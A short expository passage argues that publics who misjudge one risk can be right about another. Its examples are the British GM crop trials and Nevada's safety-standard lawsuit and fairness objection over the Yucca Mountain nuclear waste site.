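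Publics that misjudged one risk were sometimes right about another. The British trials found a danger to wildlife, even if GM food was safe to eat. Nevada may have overestimated the danger of Yucca Mountain, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff concluded in 2014 and 2015 that the design met most of the safety requirements. But the state had also sued because the government's safety standard covered only the first 10,000 years, although scientific advisers had warned that the greatest exposure might come much later. A federal court sided with Nevada in 2004, and the government extended the standard to a million years.

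Nevada residents also had a fairness objection that no safety finding could resolve. Their state has no nuclear power plants, and they asked why they should take the waste from electricity that other states had used.
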